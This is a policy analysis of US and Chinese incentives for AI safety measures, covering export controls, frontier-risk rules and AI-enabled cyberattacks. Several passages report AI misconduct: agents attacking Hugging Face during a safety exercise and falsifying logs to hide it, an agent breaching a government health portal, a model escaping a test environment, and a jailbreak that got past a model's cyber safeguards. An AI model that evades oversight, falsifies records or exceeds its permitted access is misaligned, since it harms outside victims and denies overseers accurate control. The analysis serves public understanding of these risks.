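AI is central to the leadership's plans for growth. China's core AI industries were worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion, in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A national program called "AI Plus" aims to spread the technology through science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. Chen's essay, translated by Cowhig in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), opens by saying that China must treat innovation as "the primary driving force, and security as the baseline requirement." Under this formula, officials must prevent unacceptable harm while they push ahead, but it doesn't specify how much harm is unacceptable.

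Another view is that failing to develop is the greatest threat. The 2025 white paper devotes a chapter to strengthening security through development. Its preface goes back to the Opium War, a defeat that Chinese leaders often cite as proof that backward countries get beaten. On this view, a safety rule that delayed China's progress by a year would make the country less safe. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, told the Hong Kong forum that "development is paramount."

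Because China's strategy is to release open-weight models, safety measures have a drawback for it that most American developers don't face to the same degree. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world, and Xi encouraged open source in his July speech. Openness suits a country short of advanced chips, because users run the models on their own hardware. Openness also makes it harder for Washington to cut other countries off from Chinese AI.

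An American company that finds a dangerous ability in a closed model can screen its customers or withdraw the model. A Chinese company can't take back a model's parameters once it has released them, so it has to either remove the ability before release and hope that users can't restore it, or keep the parameters to itself.

According to The Straits Times, Chinese developers reply that openness helps defenders, who can inspect and modify the models. For example, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

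Chinese companies began to limit their open-weight strategy in the autumn of 2026, when Alibaba withheld its flagship model's parameters and Tencent weakened its model's cyber abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a threshold "where it's actually possible to do harm." Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons, since a company can charge for access to a closed model. Still, Chinese companies seem willing to give up some openness when the danger, or the government's displeasure, is large enough.

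Finally, a country that is behind has reason to distrust limits proposed by the country that is ahead. If both stopped improving their models today, the United States would keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted. Amodei's essay supports this suspicion, since he asked for both a slowdown and continued chip controls. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook," according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*. In the same article, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to computing power. Chen's fourth risk is the official version of this complaint.

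Chinese leaders can reasonably suspect that a freeze on AI development is meant to keep China behind. They have much less reason to suspect this of a test for whether a model can help make a pathogen, because China can run that test and keep catching up. Beijing might still object if American officials wrote the test or wanted to inspect the inner workings of a Chinese model.

### Who advises the leadership

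Some of China's best-known scientists have argued for caution. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024) reports that Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has warned that reckless AI development could threaten humanity. Xue Lan, who heads the state's expert committee on AI governance, and a former president of Baidu, apparently Zhang Ya-Qin, have given the same warning. But Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed program to develop AGI, and the science minister, Yin Hejun, opposed any restraint.

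Brakel judged in September 2024 that the cautious side seemed to be winning for now. He mentioned that Xi had written to Yao that June to praise his work. The letter shows that the leadership respects Yao, but not that Xi accepted Yao's warnings. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and much has happened since he made that judgment.

The Hong Kong forum suggests that the division is now less clear. Gao and Gong both opposed a general slowdown, but Gong wanted companies to be required to report accidents, and Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Xue, who moderated, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If he is right, rules that take effect only once a model reaches a dangerous threshold could come too late.

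Policy scholars have focused on dangers that Beijing and Washington share. Xiao's center at Tsinghua, which the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying founded, held talks on AI with two Western institutes in Munich in February 2026. It then published *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (2026) ("Misuse of AI by non-state actors and its effects on international security"), which includes a chapter by Sun Chenghao on terrorists' use of highly capable language models. Xiao says preventing this kind of misuse is perhaps the most promising area for early cooperation. She adds that Beijing has not yet stated a clear public agenda for its talks with Washington, so the Americans propose many of the topics.

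Xiao, who has taken part in unofficial talks, says that many experts on both sides have similar worries about where AI is heading. Her account is useful, but the Chinese experts who attend meetings with Americans about AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues at home, or at least more diplomatic in what they say.

Security officials see AI primarily in terms of rivalry with other countries. MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026) reports that Chen, the intelligence chief, wrote in April 2026 in Qiushi, the Party's main theoretical journal, that military AI was becoming a key front in the competition between great powers. Company leaders want to release products quickly, but DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both recently talked in public about AGI and the need for safety evaluation.

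Companies and universities also know more about frontier models than the officials who would regulate them, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap." Outsiders can't see whom Xi listens to, so the rules that emerge are a better guide to whose views prevail. The export bans that Beijing proposed in October 2026 fit the security officials' view of AI as a strategic asset better than Yao's view of it as a danger to humanity.

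### Should the Party want American-style safety frameworks?

Self-interest alone is arguably enough reason for the Party to require catastrophic-risk frameworks like California's. In a typical framework, the developer states which abilities would be too dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if a model has them. China's leaders have asked for early risk warning and emergency response, and TC260 lists help with weapons of mass destruction and uncontrolled self-copying among its concerns. Requiring frameworks would be a direct way to act on both. The CAC could enforce the requirement, since it already makes companies pass far more intrusive content tests. The burden would be small compared with the harm from a catastrophe that killed Chinese citizens and weakened the Party's authority. Binding rules at home would also make China's appeals for cooperation more credible in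 Washington.

Most of this argument seems right, but its weak step is inferring that China's leaders will act on their interest in AI safety. TC260 has issued warnings since 2024, and no binding rule on catastrophic risk has followed. Slow procedures can't fully explain this, because in 2023 Beijing issued binding rules for public chatbots within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

The delay has several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. Officials may think that Chinese models are not dangerous enough yet, in which case they should introduce tests as the models improve. The draft standard for agents and the companies' recent cuts to cyber abilities are some evidence for this. Officials may also lack the expertise to write good rules, but they would gain it with time. Or they may care about catastrophic risk but care more about speed, in which case the guidance would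 stay voluntary even after they understood the danger well.

A national AI law could help show whether Beijing puts speed first. China has no comprehensive AI law, but The Free Press Journal reports that Beijing confirmed in May that it was speeding up work on one. A law that regulates content but doesn't require tests for catastrophic abilities would be strong evidence that Beijing does put speed first.

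The duty to publish is probably the hardest part of the American approach for the Party to accept. The CAC can demand test results in private, but public frameworks would let outsiders compare companies and criticize the regulator for approving a weak framework. A Chinese version might therefore require similar tests but send the results only to the state, which would make the models safer without doing much to reassure Washington.

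### What each incentive predicts

The table shows which way each incentive pushes Beijing on each of the five kinds of measure. The entries are inferences, because Chinese officials rarely discuss their motives for individual measures.

| Incentive | Testing | Incident reporting | Keeping capabilities from non-state actors | Human control of weapons | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political security and social order | For, above all content tests | For reports to the state, against publishing them | For | For, to keep weapons under Party command | Little effect |
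| Avoiding a catastrophe | For | For | For | For, above all nuclear weapons | For, if the United States joins |
| Standing abroad | For | For | For | For | Against an American-led limit |
| Avoiding accidents that discredit the industry | For | For private reports, against public ones | For | Little effect | Little effect |
| Growth, and development as security | Against slow or costly tests | Little effect | Against losing customers | Against rules that weaken the military | Against |
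| Open-weight strategy | Against tests that delay releases | Little effect | Against | Little effect | Little effect |
| Suspicion of the leader's rules | Against foreign inspectors | Against sharing technical details | Little effect | Against one-sided limits | Against |

Some of these incentives matter more than others. The leadership's writings repeatedly mention political security and growth, and China can easily gain standing abroad in other ways. This weighting favors testing by Chinese institutions, provided it is quick. It also favors keeping attack tools away from criminals and terrorists, since political security and fear of catastrophe are both reasons to do so. The main obstacle there is the open-weight strategy.

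China's AI incident reports are likely to stay inside China. The Party wants to know about accidents before the public does, and it usually prefers to manage news of embarrassing failures at Chinese developers. Gong proposed that the two countries align their definitions of an AI accident and decide which accidents they must report to each other. Beijing would have to give up some secrecy to do this, so it would probably want American reports in return.

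How much military advantage China would give up under a rule on AI weapons depends largely on which decisions the rule covers. In the September essay, Chen writes that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. Keeping a person in charge of launching nuclear weapons gives up little of that advantage, but requiring a person to approve every drone strike could give up a lot. A Chinese general would want to be sure that a person was approving every American drone strike too.

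China's leadership has the least reason to adopt a general limit on the pace of AI development. Fear of catastrophe is the only incentive in the table that supports one, and only if the United States is bound as well. A narrower limit might be more acceptable. Amodei's latest proposals include a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and Gao, although he insists on development, would restrict systems that can rewrite their own goals.

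## What does the United States gain and lose, and how does China enter its decisions?

Fear of catastrophe gives the United States much the same reason for caution as it gives China. But the United States leads China in AI, and American politicians mostly judge safety measures by how they would affect that lead.

### What the lead is worth

Trump told CBS in November 2026, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," which he said would put the United States at "an unbelievable disadvantage," according to Financial Express. Military planners want AI that finds weaknesses in enemy networks and guides weapons faster than an opponent can respond. Companies want to sell the best models to the rest of the world. Many people who worry about AI safety also want the United States to keep its lead. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, says anyone who takes superintelligence seriously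 will be reluctant to let dictators have it.

Alexander divides the race into computing power, the models that companies train with it, and the uses of those models. Writing in 2025, he estimated that the United States had ten times China's computing power, which he thought amounted to one or two years of progress in models. He expected China to do best at putting models to use, because it already outdoes the United States in most advanced manufacturing. A slightly worse model that pilots drones and runs factories may give a country more power than a better one that only answers questions. If he is right, a few weeks of extra testing would do the United States little harm unless its armed forces and companies would have used the model in those weeks.

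The United States also has its own reasons for caution. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were American, and the country with the most capable models is likely to see new kinds of accident first.

Keeping China behind can reduce US companies' revenue. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold China $2.4 billion of licensed data center products in one quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, was the loudest advocate of those sales.

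Elections and scandals also affect American decisions. After Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump said he was ready to work with them on safeguards. That same month, Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a woman whom American officials were investigating for possible links to Chinese intelligence and chip smuggling. Business Standard reports that the scandal emboldened members of Congress who wanted stricter export controls. Political pressure in late 2026 therefore favored both more safeguards at home and fewer chips for China.

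### "China would win" as an argument against rules at home

Opponents of American AI rules cited foreign competition well before Trump's recent remarks. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in part that rules affecting national security and American competitiveness should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September for a different stated reason, which was that it singled out models by size, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

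The argument became more prominent in Washington after January 2025, when DeepSeek released a model that Trump called a wake-up call. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety." Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, presented the ban as a way to beat China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Trump revived the idea that November, writing that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race." In December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

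The argument has helped prevent binding federal rules, but it did not stop California and New York from passing laws on catastrophic risk in 2025.

In September 2026, Trump went further in a phone call with Huang, who was onstage at a conference in Los Angeles. He said critics of AI were playing into the hands of people who didn't want AI to happen, and that those people "could also be China."

By November Trump had softened enough to tell CBS "I don't mind guardrails," and he called the risks of AI manageable, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. His condition about "a deep second position," taken literally, would allow many measures, since few safety rules could turn an American lead into a distant second place. But later that month he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good," with some bad elements to manage carefully,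 and that he would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" it. Whether his condition excludes a particular measure depends on how much the measure would hold back American AI.

### What a safety measure costs

Alexander estimated the cost of the duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. These duties include safety policies, incident reports, whistleblower protection and tests for catastrophic abilities.

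He began by estimating the annual budgets of two nonprofits that already run similar tests: $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. A company would have to pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would cost at most a thousandth as much. People who worked at AI companies told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for outside audits and a way to verify the location of chips, which he thought safety advocates would ask for next.

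If the United States can afford a training run ten times as large as China's, a 2 percent increase in its cost reduces that ratio to 10 ÷ 1.02, or about 9.8. Alexander compares this with the effect of chip sales and smuggling, using projections by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The table adds a case in which safety costs ten times what he estimates.

| Change | What the ratio compares | American advantage before | American advantage after |
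|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | Largest affordable training run | 10 times | 9.8 times |
| Safety rules add 20% | Largest affordable training run | 10 times | 8.3 times |
| Chip smuggling continues at its usual rate | Computing power added in 2026 | 31 times | 10 times |
| The United States also sells China advanced chips | Computing power added in 2026 | 10 to 30 times | About 2 times |

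The 1 percent figure is only a rough guide because it comes from conversations rather than company accounts. A larger weakness is that it treats delay as a monetary cost. If the American lead is one or two years, holding back a finished model for three months uses up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, however little the tests cost. A developer can limit the loss by testing during training, or by training its next model while it tests the current one. The country's lead shrinks when a rule stops training, whereas a rule that delays a release mainly reduces the company's sales.

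Opponents also worry that light rules will lead to heavy ones. Alexander replies that most people who want to pause AI want China to pause too. But he concedes that rules strong enough to slow American AI may arrive eventually, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may also have overcome its chip shortage. The objection about China would be relevant then, he says. He suspects that some opponents attack light rules now to prevent heavy ones later. That strategy is reasonable for someone who expects regulation to grow, but it doesn't show that the light rules would let China win.

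Light rules might also help the AI industry avoid strict ones by preventing a disaster. Alexander argues that governments overreact after disasters, and that even a small AI attack could lead to strict regulation of the industry, as September 11 did for aviation. Some safety rules could even help the United States keep its lead. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, which would make it harder for Chinese spies to steal them.

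Alexander thinks rules on the everyday use of AI are more likely to help China. He describes Colorado's 2024 AI Act as requiring schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI in decisions to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. These duties fall on many small organizations and affect the part of the race where he thinks China is strongest. Someone who mainly fears losing to China therefore has more reason to oppose a law like Colorado's than a requirement to test frontier models.

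### Chips and models as instruments

If computing power matters as much as the table suggests, export controls affect the size of the American lead far more than domestic safety rules do. They are also Washington's main tool against China in AI. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips in 2022, but Trump partly reversed this in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

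In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing these chip exports to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller could ship China at most half as many of a given chip as it shipped for use in the United States, and the buyer had to keep unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the chips also had to pass independent tests in the United States and faced a 25 percent tariff on the way. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, had pressured staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

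The same administration was warning that state safety laws would let China catch up. Before the H200 decision, Alexander had already accused David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, of inconsistency for opposing both safety regulation and tight chip controls. But Huang argued that shutting American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors, and Kessler said controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem." Alexander responds that China will build its own chip industry whether or not it can buy American chips.

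Beijing itself ended up limiting the trade because it wanted Chinese companies to use domestic processors. When Nvidia announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping H200s, around 600,000 of them were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

The day before, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict another way of getting American computing power. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent time on one in a data center in another country, such as Malaysia. The new rule requires suppliers to get a license before they send advanced chips to any data center in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H200 rates at roughly 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. The rule also requires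 licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States that file monthly reports.

It also covers chips already abroad. A foreign data center needs American permission to start renting its existing chips to Chinese customers above the threshold, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

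On June 12, 2026, the US government applied export controls to AI models themselves, ordering Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5 was available to a limited group of users, and Fable 5 was a public version of the same model with more safeguards. Anthropic turned both off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

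The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak that got around Fable 5's limits on cyber tasks. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find too. It warned that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments." Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but Alexander's estimate leaves out the point behind its warning, that the cost of a safety test depends heavily on how strict the pass mark is. No developer can currently promise a model that nobody can jailbreak.

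The government lifted the order on June 30. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved. So the administration was willing to keep leading American models off the market when it saw a security risk, even though China was still racing and the administration tells other countries that it opposes robust regulation.

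### Breathing room or containment

The safety case for export controls is that a large lead gives American developers time to test their models. Alexander calls the American advantage in computing power "breathing room." A developer whose nearest Chinese rival is two years behind can spend three months on tests and still be first. If the rival is two months behind, the same delay puts the developer in second place, and the US government will be tempted to waive the tests.

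This argument works only if the United States spends the time it gains on safety. A company can also use a lead to release more products, and the export rules don't require it to do otherwise. The controls can't keep China behind indefinitely, and they give Beijing another reason to build up its own chip industry.

U.S. chip export restrictions may also feed Beijing's suspicion that Americans use safety proposals to keep China behind. China's foreign ministry said the November rule was "unjustifiably suppressing" the country's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Chen Hong, a scholar at East China Normal University, told the state-run Global Times that domestic politics and departmental power struggles were driving an American policy of "technological containment" (*Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access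 to AI chips*).

The American measures make that interpretation easier to reach. The June order responded to a safety problem but sorted users by nationality, even though an American criminal can use a jailbreak as well as a Chinese criminal can. The November rule came as the two governments were preparing for their first official dialogue on AI safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* suggests that the chip dispute might affect those talks.

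Still, China's objections to the chip rule are weak evidence that the rule would lead it to reject safety measures, because Beijing would object to losing access to chips whatever it thought about AI safety. In Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the commerce ministry threatens countermeasures and asks for consultation but does not mention the AI dialogue.

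### Would the United States match China, and keep its word?

Chinese officials can ask whether the United States would follow if China adopted a safety measure first. So far, the United States has not copied China's compulsory registration of models. Learning about Chinese rules doesn't seem to have changed Trump's position much either, since he spoke out against robust regulation soon after his CBS interviewer corrected him about them. A new Chinese rule on catastrophic risk would weaken one American argument against regulation, but companies would still dislike the cost of regulation and many Republicans the idea of it.

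Even if the United States matched China, it might not keep doing so. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. Trump revoked it less than fifteen months later, on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Three days after that, he signed an order directing officials to find and undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American AI dominance. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and his successor could revoke his AI orders the same way in January 2029.

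Some of Biden's policy survived. Trump's administration kept the Commerce Department's testing center, which began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and renamed it CAISI. The center was useful to an administration that cared about security and competition, while the reporting duty had become a symbol of Biden's approach. A measure that serves several American aims probably has a better chance of outlasting a change of president.

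American export controls have been unstable too. The Biden administration issued a rule on worldwide AI chip exports in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind it, two days before companies had to comply, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). Trump's policy then loosened in December 2025 and tightened in November 2026. The November rule may not last either, because a company challenging it in court could quote two of the Commerce Department's earlier positions. The department had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations, and it had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

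A law passed by Congress would be a more credible commitment, since a president cannot repeal it alone. A hostile administration could still enforce it weakly. The White House accord of September 2026 is a much weaker commitment because it is voluntary. State laws such as SB 53 stay in force when the presidency changes hands, but Congress could override them, and Trump has already told the Justice Department to look for state AI laws to challenge.

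## Does the danger of AI attacks on its own infrastructure give each side a reason to act?

A country can adopt a safety measure to protect its own power grid, banks and hospitals even if it doesn't trust its rival. There is a three-step argument that the need for this protection gives both the United States and China a reason to act.

1. Both economies depend on networks full of undiscovered flaws, often in the same widely used software.
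2. Capable AI models find those flaws quickly and let less skilled people exploit them.
3. Each government therefore has its own reason to secure its networks, test models for hacking ability, and monitor how people and agents use them.

Hass and Chan made a version of this argument in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says terrorists and criminals could use AI to attack either country. He thinks the two governments can work against such groups without broad trust or giving up any national interest.

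The argument leaves each government a lot of choice about how to act. A government that fears hackers can repair its networks instead of restraining its models, and it may employ hackers of its own.

### How much easier AI makes an attack

Much of the evidence that AI helps attackers comes from one model. According to S&P Global, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major browser and operating system. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* reports that one flaw, in a widely used media library, was 16 years old. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but it set up Project Glasswing to give selected companies early access so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool.

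Outside users have also reported large numbers of flaws, so the evidence does not come only from the AI company, which has an interest in calling its model uniquely powerful. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser and later fixed them, according to Scientific American. Lee Klarich of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that people around the world reported about 1,500 new flaws in open-source software in May. A month later, about a dozen companies had found more than 37,000 using Mythos alone. Both figures appear in Wallstreetcn's *企业修漏洞速度赶不上AI找漏洞* (2026) ("Companies can't fix flaws as fast as AI finds them"), which relays a report by The Information. Many of the flaws were not serious or had not yet been confirmed, and Klarich's company sells products that protect against such flaws. But the research group Epoch AI counted more reports of high-severity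 flaws in August and September than in all of 2025.

AI also seems to reduce the skill an attacker needs. In September, Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to search autonomously for flaws and found several previously unknown ones in a major security product. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, though they may already have been gifted hackers. Claude isn't officially available in China, so the case also suggests that determined users can get around a national restriction.

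Martin wrote in mid-September that reports of flaws had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate increase in cyberattacks. So there is good evidence that AI makes flaws easier to find, but much less evidence that it has already made attacks on infrastructure more common.

### How Washington and Beijing reacted to Mythos

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell held an urgent closed-door meeting about Mythos with the heads of some of the largest American banks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Banks are vulnerable partly because many still run decades-old systems. But several American banks were also testing Mythos, and one chief executive called AI "our friend," according to The Irish Times'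 *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Some regulators doubted that a coordinated global response would follow.

Chinese banks faced the same danger without access to the model. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that Glasswing grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

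In comments translated by ChinaTalk, China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC complained that Chinese finance, energy, government and health networks make heavy use of the open-source software and operating systems in which Mythos had found flaws. They said that companies in Glasswing could learn of a flaw and fix it quickly, while Chinese companies had to investigate on their own and stayed exposed for longer. The analysts probably overstate the disadvantage, because anyone can install a fix for open-source software once its maintainers publish it, but the companies in Glasswing do have a head start until then.

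Financial regulators in Hong Kong and mainland China took the danger seriously. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority, the city's banking regulator, spoke with major banks and announced a new framework for testing how well they respond to and recover from an attack, according to *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (Murdoch and Ngui, 2026). In June, Xiao's center at Tsinghua University helped run a seminar on the risks Mythos poses to finance, attended by nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026).

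Others concluded that China needed a Mythos of its own. OODA Loop's *China's cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns* reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon" and said it had made finding flaws a hundred times faster. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a "Chinese Mythos"* (2026) reports that he wanted a Chinese system for both attack and defense, and that he used the same speech to promote his company's product. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, wrote in his September essay on AI risks that capabilities like those of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, but he did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

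By August, officials in Beijing were worried that Mythos could be used as an offensive weapon, and they asked why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. They also discussed with Alibaba and other companies how to reduce the risks of Chinese models. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* reports that a social media account linked to the state broadcaster proposed that month releasing future models in tiers, with access depending on how powerful and risky their capabilities were. The proposal resembles what Anthropic did with Mythos, and it included no request for anything from Washington in return.

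Two months later, Beijing proposed banning exports of AI attack tools, and in November Tencent removed some cyber functions from its new model. This sequence fits the argument that China has reason to protect its own infrastructure, but it also fits the view that Beijing wants to keep valuable cyber capabilities for itself. Tencent's decision gives Chinese networks some protection, but an export ban alone would not stop a criminal in Shenzhen from using a Chinese model against a Chinese hospital.

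MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point in the effort to restart official talks on AI risk. The announcement also gave people like Zhou an argument for building more powerful hacking models, which safety advocates would not consider progress.

### Criminals, runaway agents and the rival state

The two governments' interests overlap most clearly when the attackers are criminals or terrorists, because neither government gains when a gang shuts down a hospital. Chan proposes that the two governments share limited information about attempted misuse, such as the prompts attackers use and the kinds of groups involved, so that companies in both countries can recognize the same tactics.

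It can be hard to tell criminals from government hackers. Blaze Media's *China's hackers are hiding in plain sight* (2026), an opinion column that favors a tougher policy, summarizes an American case against a group called QTFY. Prosecutors say the group worked for a private company in Nanjing and sold hacking services to customers including China's security ministry and military. They list the Federal Reserve, hospitals and power companies among its targets, though the public evidence doesn't show that the hackers got into all of them. If the accusation is right, a measure that denied capable models to hackers for hire could also deny them to some of Beijing's own suppliers.

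AI agents that act without authorization are a simpler case because no government chose the attack. VOA reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models joined the July attack on Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, later judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the exercise was scored. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. Each incident harmed an outsider, and neither gave the United States an intelligence or military advantage.

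China has reason to expect similar accidents, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a British test environment the same year. Its government wants both Chinese and American agents to leave Chinese networks alone. Better containment in either country also makes a government less likely to mistake an accident for an attack, the danger Xiao raised.

The two governments have much less in common when each fears an attack by the other. Each wants its own networks to be safe and its rival's to stay open to attack. Before the September summit, Washington reportedly planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *What the US-China AI talks are really about*). Such talks can help each government learn what the other would treat as an act of war, but they don't remove either government's reason to want better tools of attack.

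### Both governments want the weapons

In February 2024, American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, a group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water companies. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The agencies concluded that the group was pre-positioning, or gaining access in peacetime in order to disrupt services in a crisis or war. China denied the accusation.

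Beijing makes a similar accusation against the United States. In October 2025, its security ministry said it had proof that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence agency, had infiltrated China's National Time Service Center. A foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, later said the NSA had also put in place the means to disrupt the center, and that Washington had never addressed the issue, according to Global Times' *China rejects US cyber smear*. Both governments have an interest in making such accusations, but both countries also have large hacking agencies and a reason to use them.

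AI makes those agencies more useful. Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* expects Chinese state groups to be among the best placed to exploit AI, since they have government resources and a domestic AI industry behind them. Martin reports that leaked documents appeared to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing attacks on neighboring countries' critical infrastructure, and perhaps for training AI to support those attacks. Chen's essay does not mention China's own operations.

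Both governments have their own hackers, which weakens the infrastructure argument in two ways. First, an agency that finds a software flaw can report it, so that everyone's software becomes safer, or keep it for a future attack and leave its own country's companies exposed. The more flaws AI finds, the more often agencies face that choice. Second, neither government is likely to accept a measure that prevents its own hackers from using the best models. The two countries' 2015 cyber agreement was mainly about the theft of trade secrets and did not settle this problem.

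But a government can keep a capability for itself while denying it to everyone else. When the American government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, it kept the more capable Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users, as MacCarthy and Schonander reported in July. China could release models that refuse to help with attacks while its security ministry used versions without those limits. This arrangement would protect both countries from ordinary criminals, but it would not reassure an American official worried about Volt Typhoon.

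### Why not just fix the networks?

A state may protect itself better by hardening its networks than by restraining its AI models. Hardening means repairing flaws, replacing old equipment and preparing to recover after an attack. It helps against criminals, foreign spies and runaway AI agents, whichever country's model is involved, while an American rule on American models does not stop an attacker who uses a Chinese one.

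A country can also harden its infrastructure without an agreement with a rival. *The Cyber Gap*, by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, recommends that the United States improve information sharing about Chinese hacking campaigns, penalize those campaigns, make networks more resilient and strengthen the federal workforce. These measures focus on networks and deterrence rather than on AI models. Hong Kong's banking regulator similarly responded to Mythos by testing the banks.

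Repairing flaws quickly takes many people and a lot of money. Bank of America is hiring 1,000 contractors to do it with the help of Mythos and other AI tools, Wallstreetcn reports. A large American energy supplier with a security budget of about $30 million has already started spending next year's budget. A small water utility or a rural hospital in either country has far fewer people to do the same work. Until these smaller organizations catch up, governments have reason to delay attackers' access to the most capable models.

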